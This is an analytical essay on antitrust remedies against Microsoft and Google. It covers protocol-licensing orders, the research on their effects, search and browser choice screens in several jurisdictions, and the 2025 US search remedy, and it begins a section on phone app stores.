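In August 2002 Microsoft delivered more than 5,000 pages of documentation, produced by ten technical writers, along with a licence. Licensees had to deposit $50,000 against future royalties, could not transfer their rights, and needed a valid business purpose. At first Microsoft also required interested firms to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Later it set royalties by task, so that a firm making a file server paid for different protocols from one that streamed video.

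Almost a year later, four companies had signed the licence. Kollar-Kotelly was "very, very concerned", and Microsoft and the government tried to find more licensees. Microsoft simplified the licence, lowered the royalties, ran full-page advertisements in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *San Jose Mercury News*, and contacted more than a hundred firms again.

| Date | Licensees | Details |
|---|---|---|
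| July 2003 | 4 | |
| January 2004 | 11 | All but one for limited tasks, chiefly media streaming |
| April 2004 | 14 | Includes Sun |
| June 2007 | 41 | 29 under the royalty programme, 12 royalty-free; 13 firms with products on sale |
| After August 2009 | 55 | 42 with royalties |
| April 2011 | 49 | 29 with royalties, 7 with a fixed fee, 13 royalty-free; 24 firms with products on sale |

The later counts come from reports that the U.S. Department of Justice filed with the court. The last report (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011) came three weeks before the judgments were due to expire. The court had extended section III.E by several years because the documentation was taking so long.

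Software engineers working for the court's technical monitor struggled to write working programs from the documentation. By February 2006 they had reported more than 1,000 problems to Microsoft, which had resolved about 300. That May Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation from scratch. By June 2007 about 350 of its employees were working on the American and European protocol programmes. By then it had also offered licensees 500 hours of free technical support and access to the Windows source code, and had suspended the royalties in August 2006. Two licensees attended an event it held in December 2006 for testing their products with Microsoft's engineers.

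### Why so few firms signed

Page and Childers think the remedy was a mistake from the start. (They thank David Heiner, a lawyer at Microsoft, for his help with the article.) They mainly argue that developers did not need the protocols. A firm that wanted its server to work with Windows PCs could use public standards or write a small PC program that used Windows's published APIs. Novell, whose NetWare competed directly with Microsoft's servers, wrote its own PC software, which offered users more features than Microsoft's. Nobody asked developers whether they wanted the licences until more than a year after the judgments, when the government surveyed firms that had turned them down. Some replied that they had no use for the protocols.

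They add that a company hoping to replace Windows would be especially reluctant to build its product on technology licensed from Microsoft. This seems to me the most damaging point, because section III.E was meant for such companies. By 2007 six firms had taken the general licence that might have supported a new platform. Three had products on sale, two had never opened the documentation, and one had gone out of business.

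Page and Childers also argue that because the remedy did not respond to anything illegal, the judge had no proven harm by which to measure its success. She and the plaintiffs instead tracked the number of licensees and kept asking Microsoft to do more. An order to disclose about 120 protocols that Microsoft already used became a large software project supervised by a judge who was not an engineer.

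The evidence for their strongest claim, that most developers did not want the protocols "in any form and at any price", is weaker. In the same survey, other firms complained about the royalties, the legal restrictions and the lack of source code. The ban on passing on rights was also a serious obstacle for free software, whose authors let anyone copy and change their code. Page and Childers were also writing in 2007, before Microsoft put the documentation on its website in February 2008, free to anyone. According to the Justice Department's reports, people had downloaded the documents more than half a million times by 2011. After the 2008 release, a company needed a licence only for Microsoft's patents, so the later figures in the table leave out anyone who only read the documentation. But downloading the documents does not mean building a product, and nothing in the reports suggests that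 any of the licensed products threatened Windows.

Evans and colleagues, writing two years before Page and Childers, defended the judgments as a whole. They thought the critics were comparing the outcome with an ideal remedy instead of with what would have happened if the government had never sued. They argued that the judgments did more than answer the violations and avoided the harm that a break-up or forced redesign of Windows would have done to consumers. This was faint praise, since they believed Microsoft should have won the case. Still, a remedy can discourage bad conduct even if nobody uses its most expensive part.

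### The European order on work group servers

The European Commission treated Microsoft's refusal to disclose interfaces as the offence itself. Sun had asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make its Solaris servers work properly with Windows networks, and Microsoft had refused. In March 2004 the Commission held that the refusal was an abuse of a dominant position and fined Microsoft €497 million. It also ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without a media player.

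The disclosure order covered work group servers, the machines that store files, manage printing and keep user accounts in an office. Microsoft had more than 60% of that market. The order covered fewer kinds of server than section III.E, which applied to all of them, but it was broader in a more important way because it included the protocols that servers use with one another. An office often has several servers that share a list of users and passwords. A rival that knew only how Windows PCs communicate with servers could serve files to them, but it could not easily replace one Windows server in such a group.

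Microsoft did not have to reveal its source code, and it could charge a reasonable price for the interface information. Most of the later conflict was about the quality of the documentation and what price was reasonable.

In November 2005 the Commission decided that the documentation was inadequate and the prices too high, and threatened a penalty of €2 million a day. In July 2006 it imposed a €280.5 million penalty for the inadequate documentation and raised the threatened daily penalty to €3 million. In March 2007 it warned Microsoft again about the prices, arguing that the protocols contained little significant innovation. Microsoft had initially asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information alone, and more for its patents.

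On September 17, 2007, the Court of First Instance upheld the disclosure order and the original fine. Within weeks, Microsoft agreed to supply the information for a single payment of €10,000, with an optional patent licence at 0.4% of revenue. In February 2008 the Commission fined it another €899 million for the prices it had charged before the agreement, and in 2012 the court reduced this to €860 million. After the reduction, the three fines totalled about €1.64 billion.

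The new terms mattered most to Samba, a free program that lets computers running Linux and other systems share files and printers with Windows machines. Linux is a free operating system that many firms run on their servers. Samba's volunteers had worked out Microsoft's protocols by watching network traffic, and their copy was good but imperfect. They could not accept a licence with a per-copy royalty because they had no way of counting copies. In December 2007 a non-profit foundation paid the €10,000 on behalf of Samba and other free software projects. Under the deal, developers who signed a confidentiality agreement could read the documentation and publish the code they wrote with its help. Microsoft kept its patents but had to list them so developers could avoid them.

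Five years later, in December 2012, the project released Samba 4, which could act as the central server that manages users and passwords in a Windows network. That job had previously required a Microsoft server. Samba's developers credited Microsoft's documentation, and this is the clearest case of forced disclosure helping a product. But Samba 4 arrived more than eight years after the Commission's order, when many companies were moving this kind of work to remote data centres.

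The American authorities thought their remedy and the European one should converge, and in 2006 they adopted a documentation standard based on Europe's. Page and Childers object that American courts should not have imported a standard from a case that rested on a duty American law does not recognise. Their legal objection is reasonable, but the step made sense as engineering because Microsoft was documenting many of the same protocols for both remedies.

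### Whether Microsoft gained from poor interoperability

The European case raised a question that economists had debated for decades: why would a company with a monopoly on PC operating systems want to make other firms' servers work badly? People buy PCs partly for what they can do on a network, so good servers from any maker raise the value of Windows, and Microsoft could collect that value by charging more for Windows. Economists associated with the University of Chicago used this reasoning to argue that a monopolist seldom gains from spoiling a neighbouring market.

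*Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, 2017) offers an explanation of why Microsoft would make rival servers work badly with Windows, based on differences among customers. Some buyers are sensitive to the price of a PC and do not want a server, while others will buy PCs at almost any price and want servers too. Microsoft would like to charge the second group more, but it has to sell Windows to both at about the same price. It can instead keep Windows fairly cheap and charge a high price for the server software that only the second group buys. Competition from rival servers prevents this, and Microsoft can weaken that competition by making those servers work badly with Windows.

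Doing so also has a cost, because some customers will buy fewer PCs if their servers work less well. It pays Microsoft to reduce interoperability a little further if

(margin on a server system ÷ margin on a PC system) > (PC sales lost ÷ server sales gained)

Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft earns $40 on each copy of Windows for a PC and $600 on each copy for a server. A small reduction in interoperability wins it 1,000 more server customers and loses it 5,000 PC sales. Microsoft earns 15 times as much on a server copy as on a PC copy and loses only five PC sales for each server customer it gains. The change is therefore profitable, since Microsoft gains $600,000 on servers and loses $200,000 on PCs.

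The real margins were not public, so Genakos and colleagues estimated them from quarterly US sales and prices of PCs and servers between 1996 and 2001, using a model of how different kinds of customers choose. They found that Microsoft had an incentive to reduce interoperability, which was strongest around 2000. Over the same years Microsoft's share of work group server systems rose from 20% to nearly 60%. In a 1997 email Bill Gates wrote of using new protocols to "lock out Sun and Oracle specifically".

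Kühn and Van Reenen acknowledge that showing an incentive does not prove Microsoft acted on it. Their method cannot distinguish whether Microsoft's share rose because rival servers worked worse with Windows or because its own servers had improved. They had also consulted for Sun, whose complaint started the European case, so economists on both sides had worked for interested parties. Still, their finding is hard to reconcile with Page and Childers's argument. If server makers could work with Windows equally well by other means, Microsoft would have gained little from making its protocols hard to use.

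Microsoft argued that forced disclosure would discourage invention, including its own. In an earlier paper, *Interoperability and market foreclosure in the European Microsoft case*, Kühn and Van Reenen replied that the effects on innovation were not clearly negative, because disclosure would reduce what Microsoft gained from new protocols but increase what its rivals gained from better servers.

### Patents, profits and entry after the settlement

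*Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) is the best attempt to measure what happened to invention after the American case. It covers public American companies that made infrastructure software, the programs that businesses run behind the scenes, such as databases and security tools. Microsoft sold both the leading server system on which these programs ran and competing programs, so the other firms were its complementors and, in some markets, its rivals.

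Gartner, a market research firm, divided the industry into five markets. Microsoft was a major seller in two of them, with 16% of database management and 15% of developer tools. In the other three (application integration, network management and security), it had less than 2%. Thatchenkery and Katila reasoned that if the case held Microsoft back, firms in the first two markets should be affected most. They used these firms as the treated group and firms in the other three markets as the control group.

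Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. In an invented example, treated firms go from 3 patents a year to 8, while control firms go from 5 to 6. The method assumes that the treated firms would have gained 1 patent a year anyway, as the control firms did, and attributes the other 4 to the intervention. This estimate is right only if, without the intervention, patenting would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

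The data covered 1998 to 2004, three years on either side of the 2001 settlement. To make the groups more alike, Thatchenkery and Katila matched firms by region, size, age as a public company, research spending and earlier results, which left 66 firms. They counted the patents each firm applied for and later received, and measured profit as a share of sales.

Patents in the treated group rose by about 70% relative to the control group, or an estimated 4.2 a year for each firm. The rise came from firms with less than 10% of their market, while larger firms showed no change. Among the few companies that worked both inside and outside Microsoft's strongholds, the share of patents in the strongholds rose from 45% to 68%. The new patents included more that later inventors cited heavily and more that they ignored, as one would expect if firms were trying a wider range of ideas.

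Thatchenkery and Katila report that profits fell while patents increased, with return on sales dropping by 9.1 percentage points relative to the control group. Their regression coefficient appears to show a much larger fall, of 58 points, and they do not reconcile the two figures. Either estimate is rough because profits in the sample varied enormously. The average firm lost 27 cents on every dollar of sales. Over ten years the fall in profits faded, but the increase in patents lasted.

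Only four public companies entered the industry between 2002 and 2004. The number of private companies fell by 30% in the treated markets and by 20% in the control markets. Firms were patenting more, but data from 3,684 product announcements showed no increase in new products.

They attribute this to the loss of support that Microsoft had been providing. A dominant platform owner provides tools, visibility and some order to makers of complementary products, but does so less willingly once the authorities are watching. Smaller firms then had to build these things for themselves. Their main example is Microsoft's own version of Java, which reviewers had praised for its speed and which Microsoft withdrew after the case. This example is weaker than it looks because Sun had also sued Microsoft over its Java licence, and Microsoft settled that suit in January 2001.

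### The dot-com crash and the number of markets

The shares of technology companies collapsed in 2000, and businesses cut their spending on software soon afterwards, at almost exactly the time Microsoft settled. A slump that hit all five markets equally would cancel out in the comparison, but one that hit databases and developer tools harder could produce the lower profits and more frequent closures seen in those markets. Thatchenkery and Katila found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the settlement. This helps address the first months of the crash but cannot rule out a difference that began in 2001 or 2002. A slump is a less likely explanation for the increase in patents, especially as the increase lasted for years.

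The small number of markets is a bigger worry. There were 66 firms, but firms in the same market share the same customers and shocks, so the study effectively compares two markets with three. Anything else that happened to databases or developer tools after 2001 would look like an effect of the settlement. Early in 2002, for example, Microsoft released .NET, a new platform for building programs, which might have led every maker of developer tools to do new research and development. Thatchenkery and Katila also ran the test allowing for firms in a market moving together and got similar results, but such corrections work poorly with only five markets.

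Some of their supporting evidence has the same weakness. After the settlement, Microsoft's sales grew by 5.4% in the treated markets and 19.3% in the control markets. They take this as a sign that the case was holding Microsoft back in the treated markets. But Microsoft was tiny in the control markets, and it is easier to grow fast from almost nothing.

### How invention could rise without the licences

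The protocol licences are very unlikely to have caused the increase in patents. By April 2004 only 14 companies had signed, mostly for limited jobs such as streaming media, and the documentation was so poor that Microsoft later had to rewrite it. The judgments' other terms probably had little direct effect either, because they protected browsers, media players and similar products on PCs and barely covered databases.

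The best explanation is that firms changed what they expected of Microsoft. Thatchenkery and Katila looked at the annual reports in which public companies list their competitors. The share of treated firms naming Microsoft fell from 91% before the settlement to 66% after it, while the share in the control group fell only from 66% to 60%. The drop came from the small firms, which were also the ones that patented more. Borland, which made developer tools, warned investors in 1998 that Microsoft was both a competitor and the maker of the operating systems its products ran on. By 2003 it mentioned only that Microsoft was a competitor.

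Even Evans and colleagues, who had ties to Microsoft, wrote that the "near-death experience" had made the company more careful to avoid the appearance of anticompetitive conduct. This is close to Wu's argument about IBM, that a lawsuit can restrain a company whatever the court finally orders. If it is right, small firms invented more because they thought they could now sell their inventions, not because of the technical information. The same evidence would also fit if Microsoft was less interested in these markets for a few years, or if smaller firms had begun to worry more about Linux and less about Microsoft.

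### Google, Linux and the Windows monopoly

The judgments did not end Microsoft's dominance of PC operating systems. Windows had 93% of the market in 2001, and Microsoft's share stayed between 85% and 95% in the following years. The dispute is about whether the case kept Microsoft from extending its control to servers, where Linux grew, and the internet, where Google grew.

Thatchenkery and Katila note that Microsoft's server share stopped rising and stayed between 45% and 60%, while Linux became a popular alternative. They suggest that the case may have helped to prevent a single winner. But Linux already had 23% of the server market in 2001, before any of the remedies took effect. It cost nothing, and it did well on web servers, which relied mostly on public protocols. In work group servers, where Microsoft's own protocols mattered most, Microsoft's share tripled in the years up to 2001,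 much of that time during the American lawsuit. The lawsuit does not seem to have restrained Microsoft where it had the most to gain, and IBM was similarly unrestrained toward makers of compatible disk drives in the 1970s.

The claim that the lawsuit helped Google is more plausible but harder to test. People reached Google's search engine through a browser, and after Netscape's defeat that browser was usually Microsoft's. Without the lawsuit, Microsoft might have built its own search service into Internet Explorer so tightly that few people looked for another, or pressed PC makers not to deal with Google. The judgments barred Microsoft from punishing PC makers for installing rival middleware, and in 2006 Dell agreed to put Google's search software on its new PCs. Jackson had found evidence that Microsoft meant to keep web programs from weakening the applications barrier, but not enough to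 show that it wanted a web that only its own browser could open.

But Google was already growing quickly before the judgments, and it did not need Microsoft's protocols. Page and Childers note that by 2007 programs such as Google's online word processor ran in most browsers on any operating system. These programs posed the same threat that Netscape once had, and they did so through the web's open standards. Microsoft was also slow, regardless of court oversight, to see how much money there was in search.

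Gates has said that the lawsuit was bad for Microsoft, and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Google's Android. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to others, such as Microsoft's own mistakes.

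## Changing defaults for media players, browsers and search

The European Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft ordered the company to disclose interface information. It also required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without a media player, because the Commission believed that people mostly use whatever comes with the computer. Regulators have since acted on the same belief about web browsers and about search engines on phones. A default is the product a device uses until its owner picks another. Most people never change it, although doing so usually takes seconds and Google has long maintained that competition is "only a click away".

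### Why people keep the default

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026) tried to separate the possible reasons with a field experiment on 2,354 American desktop users. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about two months. At the start, 96% used Google for most searches.

The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted and then guided them through setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Microsoft's Bing. If people stayed with Google because changing the setting was a bother, far more of them should have left when they were guided through the change.

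A second group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then chose again without payment. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing. So about 19% of those offered $10 ended up choosing Bing, compared with 1.2% of the people who chose without trying it. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Bing users who tried Google made much the same choices as Bing users who hadn't, which suggests they already knew how good Google was.

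A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and heard nothing more after that. Of the 81% who accepted, two thirds were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. When asked why, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

From these results Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching is close to zero, but that 34% of users persistently pay no attention to the setting. They also estimate that the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. The 21-cent drop matters because many people hardly care which engine they use. For search, then, people stay mostly because of what they believe about the rival's quality, and a default preserves that belief by ensuring that they never try the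 rival. The sample was better educated and richer than the country as a whole, and results on phones may differ from those on desktops. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google.

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices. Rivals find it hard to outbid Google because more people would keep Google as their default than would keep a rival, so each default earns Google more. Erik Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, adds that search engines improve with use, so being the default also gives a company more data to learn from. Using Bing's logs, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their work speculative.

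### Windows without a media player

Microsoft released Windows XP N, the version without its media player, in June 2005. The Commission let it keep selling the full version and did not require a lower price for the reduced one, so Microsoft charged the same for both. By Microsoft's count in April 2006, European customers had ordered 1,787 copies of XP N, or about one in 20,000 of the roughly 35.5 million copies of Windows XP as a whole.

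It is hard to see why anyone would have wanted Windows XP N, which lacked a media player but cost the same as the full version. IBM, by contrast, had cut its hardware prices by 3% when it began to charge for programs. PC makers could already install a competing player next to Microsoft's, and with XP N they would have had to handle support calls from customers whose videos didn't play. The remedy also didn't introduce users to other players. People who bought a computer in a shop never learned that they had a choice, because the manufacturer had already chosen the version for them.

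### The browser screen on Windows

The Commission tried a different design for browsers. To settle a second case, about the tying of Internet Explorer to Windows, Microsoft promised in December 2009 to show European users a choice screen for five years. From March 2010, Windows Update delivered it to people whose default browser was Internet Explorer, including those who had owned their computers for years. The screen listed twelve browsers, but users first saw only the five best known (Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Opera) and had to scroll sideways for the others. The order of the five was meant to be random, but Rob Weir, an engineer at IBM, ran the program many times and found that Internet Explorer came last about half the time. Microsoft soon corrected the shuffle.

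The Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the screen by November 2010, but many people keep several browsers, so not every download was a switch. StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, recorded Internet Explorer's share of European browsing falling by roughly eight points that year. Its share fell about as much worldwide, though most of the world had no screen. Google was advertising Chrome heavily, and Chrome gained in Europe and elsewhere.

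A 2011 update to Windows 7 accidentally left out the browser choice screen, and from May 2011 until July 2012 about 15 million users who should have seen it did not. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own compliance reports, fined the company €561 million in March 2013. Internet Explorer went on losing European users while the screen was missing, so it would almost certainly have declined without the screen. The screen may have helped small browsers such as Opera, which reported a surge of downloads in the first weeks after it was introduced.

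### The 2018 Android decision

Google's phone operating system, Android, is free, but phone makers also want the Play Store, where users get most of their apps. In July 2018 the European Commission found that Google licensed the Play Store only to manufacturers that installed its search app and Chrome and promised not to sell phones with modified versions of Android. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which is still the largest antitrust fine in the EU's history, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*. In 2022 the General Court struck out a finding about certain revenue-sharing deals and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal on July 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026).

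The decision required Google to stop the tying but let it choose how. Google first tried unbundling. From October 2018, European manufacturers could license Search and Chrome separately for free but had to pay for the rest of Google's package. Google also offered to pay them for installing Chrome prominently and to share search revenue with them. Google's share of mobile searches did not visibly change. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025), the most thorough study of these remedies, attributes this in its online appendix to the payments, which probably gave manufacturers enough reason to keep installing Google's products.

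In April 2019 Google began to show existing users choice screens listing search apps and browsers when they opened the Play Store. In March 2020 it replaced the search list with a screen that appeared while people set up a new phone. The choice now mattered more, because it set the search engine for both the home screen search box and Chrome, and downloaded the engine's app.

For the first eighteen months, Google sold places on the screen. In each country, search companies bid the amount they would pay whenever a user picked them, and the top three joined Google on the screen. Each winner paid the fourth-highest bid. *Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) shows that this rule favoured companies that earned more from each user over companies that more users would pick. In an invented example, one engine earns €10 from each user through aggressive advertising, and 2% of people who see it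 would pick it. Another earns €3 from each user, and 10% would pick it. If they pay each time a user picks them, the first can offer up to €10 and the second only €3, so the less popular engine wins. If they pay for each appearance on the screen, the first can offer up to 20 cents and the second 30 cents, so the more popular engine wins.

DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and other small search engines complained publicly, and in September 2021 Google made places on the choice screen free. The screen then listed up to twelve engines, with the country's five most popular at the top in random order.

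### Russia, Turkey and Europe compared

Russia and Turkey had brought their own cases against Google, both over contracts that kept competitors off Android phones. Researchers can therefore compare three remedies for much the same conduct.

| | Russia | European Economic Area | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Choice screen | Choice screen | Changed contracts with phone makers; no screen |
| Start | April 2017 | March 2020 | January 2020 |
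| People reached | Owners of existing phones, through an update; from August 2017, also buyers of new ones | Buyers of new phones and tablets | Buyers of phones whose makers chose another engine |
| Engines on offer | Google, Yandex and Mail.ru | Google and three auction winners; later up to twelve | Whatever the phone maker negotiated |
| Fall in Google's share of mobile search | Over 10 points | Under 1 point | Over 10 points |

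The estimates in the last row come from Decarolis and colleagues, who applied difference-in-differences to StatCounter's monthly figures, with countries that had no remedy as the control group. An earlier version, from 2023, gave 7 points for Russia and 12 for Turkey, so the sizes depend a good deal on the specification. The estimated effect was by far the smallest in Europe in both versions.

One reason is that most Europeans never saw the screen, because they hadn't bought a new phone. But in the 2023 version, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google's share would have fallen only about 3 points if Google had shown the screen on every Android device. So even among people who saw it, nearly all picked Google. A second simulation suggested that Google would also have lost about 3 points if its strongest local rival had always been on the list. Google's 2021 redesign then guaranteed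 popular rivals a place, and Google's share did not fall further, at least in the first few months covered by their appendix.

The appendix sets out a model that helps to explain the gap with Russia. It assumes that people compare Google with only one other engine, the one they know best. In slightly simplified notation:

rival's share = reach × awareness × [½ + (Vr − Vg + e(Mr − Mg)) / 2t]

Reach is the proportion of users whom the remedy leads to consider an alternative, and awareness is the chance that this rival is the one they have in mind. The expression in brackets is the chance that they then prefer it. V is quality and M is existing market share, for the rival (r) and Google (g), while e is the strength of the network effect and t is how much people's tastes differ. Because the terms multiply, one low term is enough to keep the rival's share low. If a screen reaches a fifth of users,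 half of those think of the rival and a fifth of those prefer it, the rival gets 2% of users. If it reaches everyone, nine in ten think of the rival and four in ten of those prefer it, the rival gets 36%. Yandex was already a household name in Russia, and the screen reached nearly every Android phone there, whereas few Europeans had a comparable alternative in mind.

Turkey's remedy let phone makers sell the default to someone else, so it did not depend on what users knew. It also banned Google from paying phone makers in ways that would recreate the old restrictions. The competition authority rejected Google's first new contracts and imposed a daily fine, and reports circulated that Google would stop licensing its apps for new phones in Turkey. Google submitted acceptable contracts in January 2020. That May, Yandex, whose complaint had started the case, announced that it had become the default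 on phones from Huawei, a large Chinese manufacturer.

This deal complicates the estimate because Huawei needed another search engine anyway. The American government had restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and Huawei's new phones came without Google's apps in every country. Some of Yandex's gain in Turkey may therefore be due to American sanctions. Still, the Turkish result is consistent with the American experiment, in which people whose default changed mostly kept the new one for weeks.

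### Browser screens under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, has required browser choice screens on phones since March 7, 2024. Apple and Google implemented the rule quite differently. Apple showed its screen to every iPhone user in the EU who opened Safari, its own browser, after installing the new version of its operating system. At first people could tap "Not Now". In version 18.2, released in December 2024, Apple removed that option, made users scroll through the whole list before choosing, and showed the screen again to those whose default was still Safari. It also put the chosen browser in Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen.

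Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset phones, and only where Chrome was the default. Existing Pixel phones also got it. Chrome normally kept its place in the bottom row even when the user had chosen another browser.

Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, used this difference to test how much the design matters. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave them weekly counts of active copies from 2022 to 2025 in 27 EU countries and, for comparison, 43 others. From fifteen months after the rule took effect, daily use of Firefox was 113% higher on Apple's devices and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been.

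The timing of the gains supports the idea that the screens caused them. On iPhones the gain reached about 54% by the third month and then stayed almost level, at about 59% in December 2024. By March 2025, after the stricter version of the screen had come out, it was about 98%. On Android there was no measurable gain in the first month, but one built up slowly as people replaced their phones.

Akesson and colleagues also estimate the effect on the Android users who saw a screen. In a survey, 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If all of those phones had shown the screen, a 12% overall rise would mean a 33% rise among the people who saw it (0.12 ÷ 0.36). Samsung makes about half of European Android phones, and some don't have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung phone had shown the screen, the rise among those who saw it would be 68%. Both figures are probably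 too high, because by the fifteenth month more than a year's worth of buyers had seen the screen.

These percentages start from a small base. Over the four years, an average of about 870,000 copies of Firefox ran each day on Apple's devices in the EU, which has about 450 million people, and 3.9 million ran on Android. A doubling on iPhones is therefore several hundred thousand users, which is consistent with Safari keeping nearly all of its users. The data cover only Firefox, so they cannot show whether the users Safari lost moved to small browsers or to Chrome, and a move to Chrome would hardly weaken Google. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which benefits from such rules, but the sudden break in the iPhone figures is hard to attribute to anything other than the rules.

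### The American order against Google search

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search through exclusive distribution deals, the same kind of conduct that European regulators had punished on Android. His six-year remedy, finished in December 2025, relies on contracts and data. He rejected a choice screen and the government's proposals to make Google sell Chrome and, if other measures failed, Android. He wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached" (opinion excerpted in Picker's 2025 casebook, *Antitrust*).

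The order stops Google from requiring a phone maker to install Search, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini AI app in exchange for other Google apps such as the Play Store. Google also can't make its payments for one of these products depend on the placement of another, or on keeping any of them in place for more than a year. Nor can it forbid a partner from carrying a competing search engine, browser or AI product. A manufacturer can put ChatGPT next to Gemini and still receive money for Google Search. The judge covered Gemini, which was not the subject of the original case, to prevent Google from repeating with AI what it had done with search.

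Google may still pay to be the default. Mehta thought a ban would hurt the companies that receive the money, such as Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. Turkish and European experience suggests that allowing these payments is the order's weak point. When manufacturers could unbundle but Google could still pay them, as in Europe after 2018, market shares did not visibly change.

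The order's other main part requires Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and records of what users clicked, but no advertising data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, show a credible plan to compete in search and pose no risk to national security. Google must also supply some rivals with search results and text ads while they build their own capacity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. The estimate from Bing's logs suggests that click data alone would not help Bing much. It also implies that a newer engine would gain more, because each additional search improves an engine less than the one before.

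The contract rules took effect on February 3, 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that by May Google had not handed over any data, because a court-appointed technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for qualifying. In October Google told the court that the government's proposed measures went beyond the order.

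Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026, and Mulholland (2026), a Google vice president, argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". The government and the states want the appeals court to stop Google from paying to be the default. In a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without a ban Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The two sides had jointly asked for an argument date as early as December 9, but the court had not scheduled one when the government filed its last brief on October 21.

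### Moving users without harming them

Choice screens seem to work when they interrupt people who already own the device, change what those people see afterwards, and offer a rival they recognise and would be happy to use. Apple's second version met the first two conditions, and Firefox was familiar enough to benefit. Russia's screen met the third by offering Yandex. A screen does little when it is shown only to people who are setting up a new phone and believe that one product is much better than the others. Most search users believe this, and many of them are right, given their own preferences.

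Allcott and colleagues used their experiment to simulate stronger remedies. If every Chrome user saw a choice screen on installing the browser, Bing's share of desktop search would rise by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but it would leave the average user worse off by $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would be too inattentive to switch back. They favour making Bing the default at first, then showing a choice screen once people have tried it. Google's share would fall by about 15 points, and users as a whole would be about as well off as before. No regulator in these cases has tried this design.

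*The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* makes a theoretical case against helping the challenger in this way. It argues that giving a weaker firm a regulated share of the defaults makes both firms compete less hard, which raises their profits at users' expense. It also finds that choice screens help users in the short run but deprive the weaker firm of the scale it needs to improve. The main simulations by Allcott and colleagues hold each engine's quality and advertising fixed, so they cannot rule out these effects.

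None of the studies of actual remedies measured whether search results or browsers got better or worse afterwards. Decarolis and colleagues found that Google's advertising revenue fell in Russia and Turkey and hardly changed in the EU, but revenue does not measure the quality of its product. The $73 loss is the only estimate of harm to users, and it comes from a simulation of a remedy that nobody has imposed.

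Another part of the American experiment suggests why these orders might have little effect on quality. The researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's search results for some of the people they had paid to use it, putting the least relevant first. Users noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true figure could be as high as 9 points. Google's internal experiments, disclosed at the trial, similarly indicated that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

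## Opening phones to other app stores and services

Besides choosing the default products that people try first, the owner of a phone platform can decide which programs run on the phone, how people pay inside them and which parts of the device those programs can use. Since 2021, courts in the United States and legislatures in Europe and Japan have made Apple and Google give up some of this control. Fees have fallen, but by November 2026 only one rival store had opened inside Google's own store. Both companies also attached charges and extra steps to the new rights, which made some of those rights hardly worth using.

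### What the owner of a phone platform controls

Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, iOS, which it does not license to other companies. Google lets manufacturers such as Samsung and Motorola use Android for free, and outside China Android runs on nearly every smartphone that is not an iPhone. Each company also runs an app store, where it writes the rules, reviews apps and can remove any that break the rules.

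For years Apple and Google kept 30% of most purchases of digital goods inside apps. They required developers to use their stores' payment systems, so the fee was hard to avoid. Google originally set its rate to match Apple's.

A developer could avoid the store only if users installed its app from a website or another store, a practice Google calls sideloading. Apple blocked this on iPhones. Android allowed it, but only after the user changed a setting and clicked through warnings.

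The operating system also limits what an app or accessory can do once the user has it. A bank's payment app needs access to the phone's short-range radio chip, and another company's smartwatch needs permission to show incoming messages. An AI assistant needs similar access to read the screen or act in other apps. Allowing rival app stores doesn't provide this access, so a different remedy is needed.

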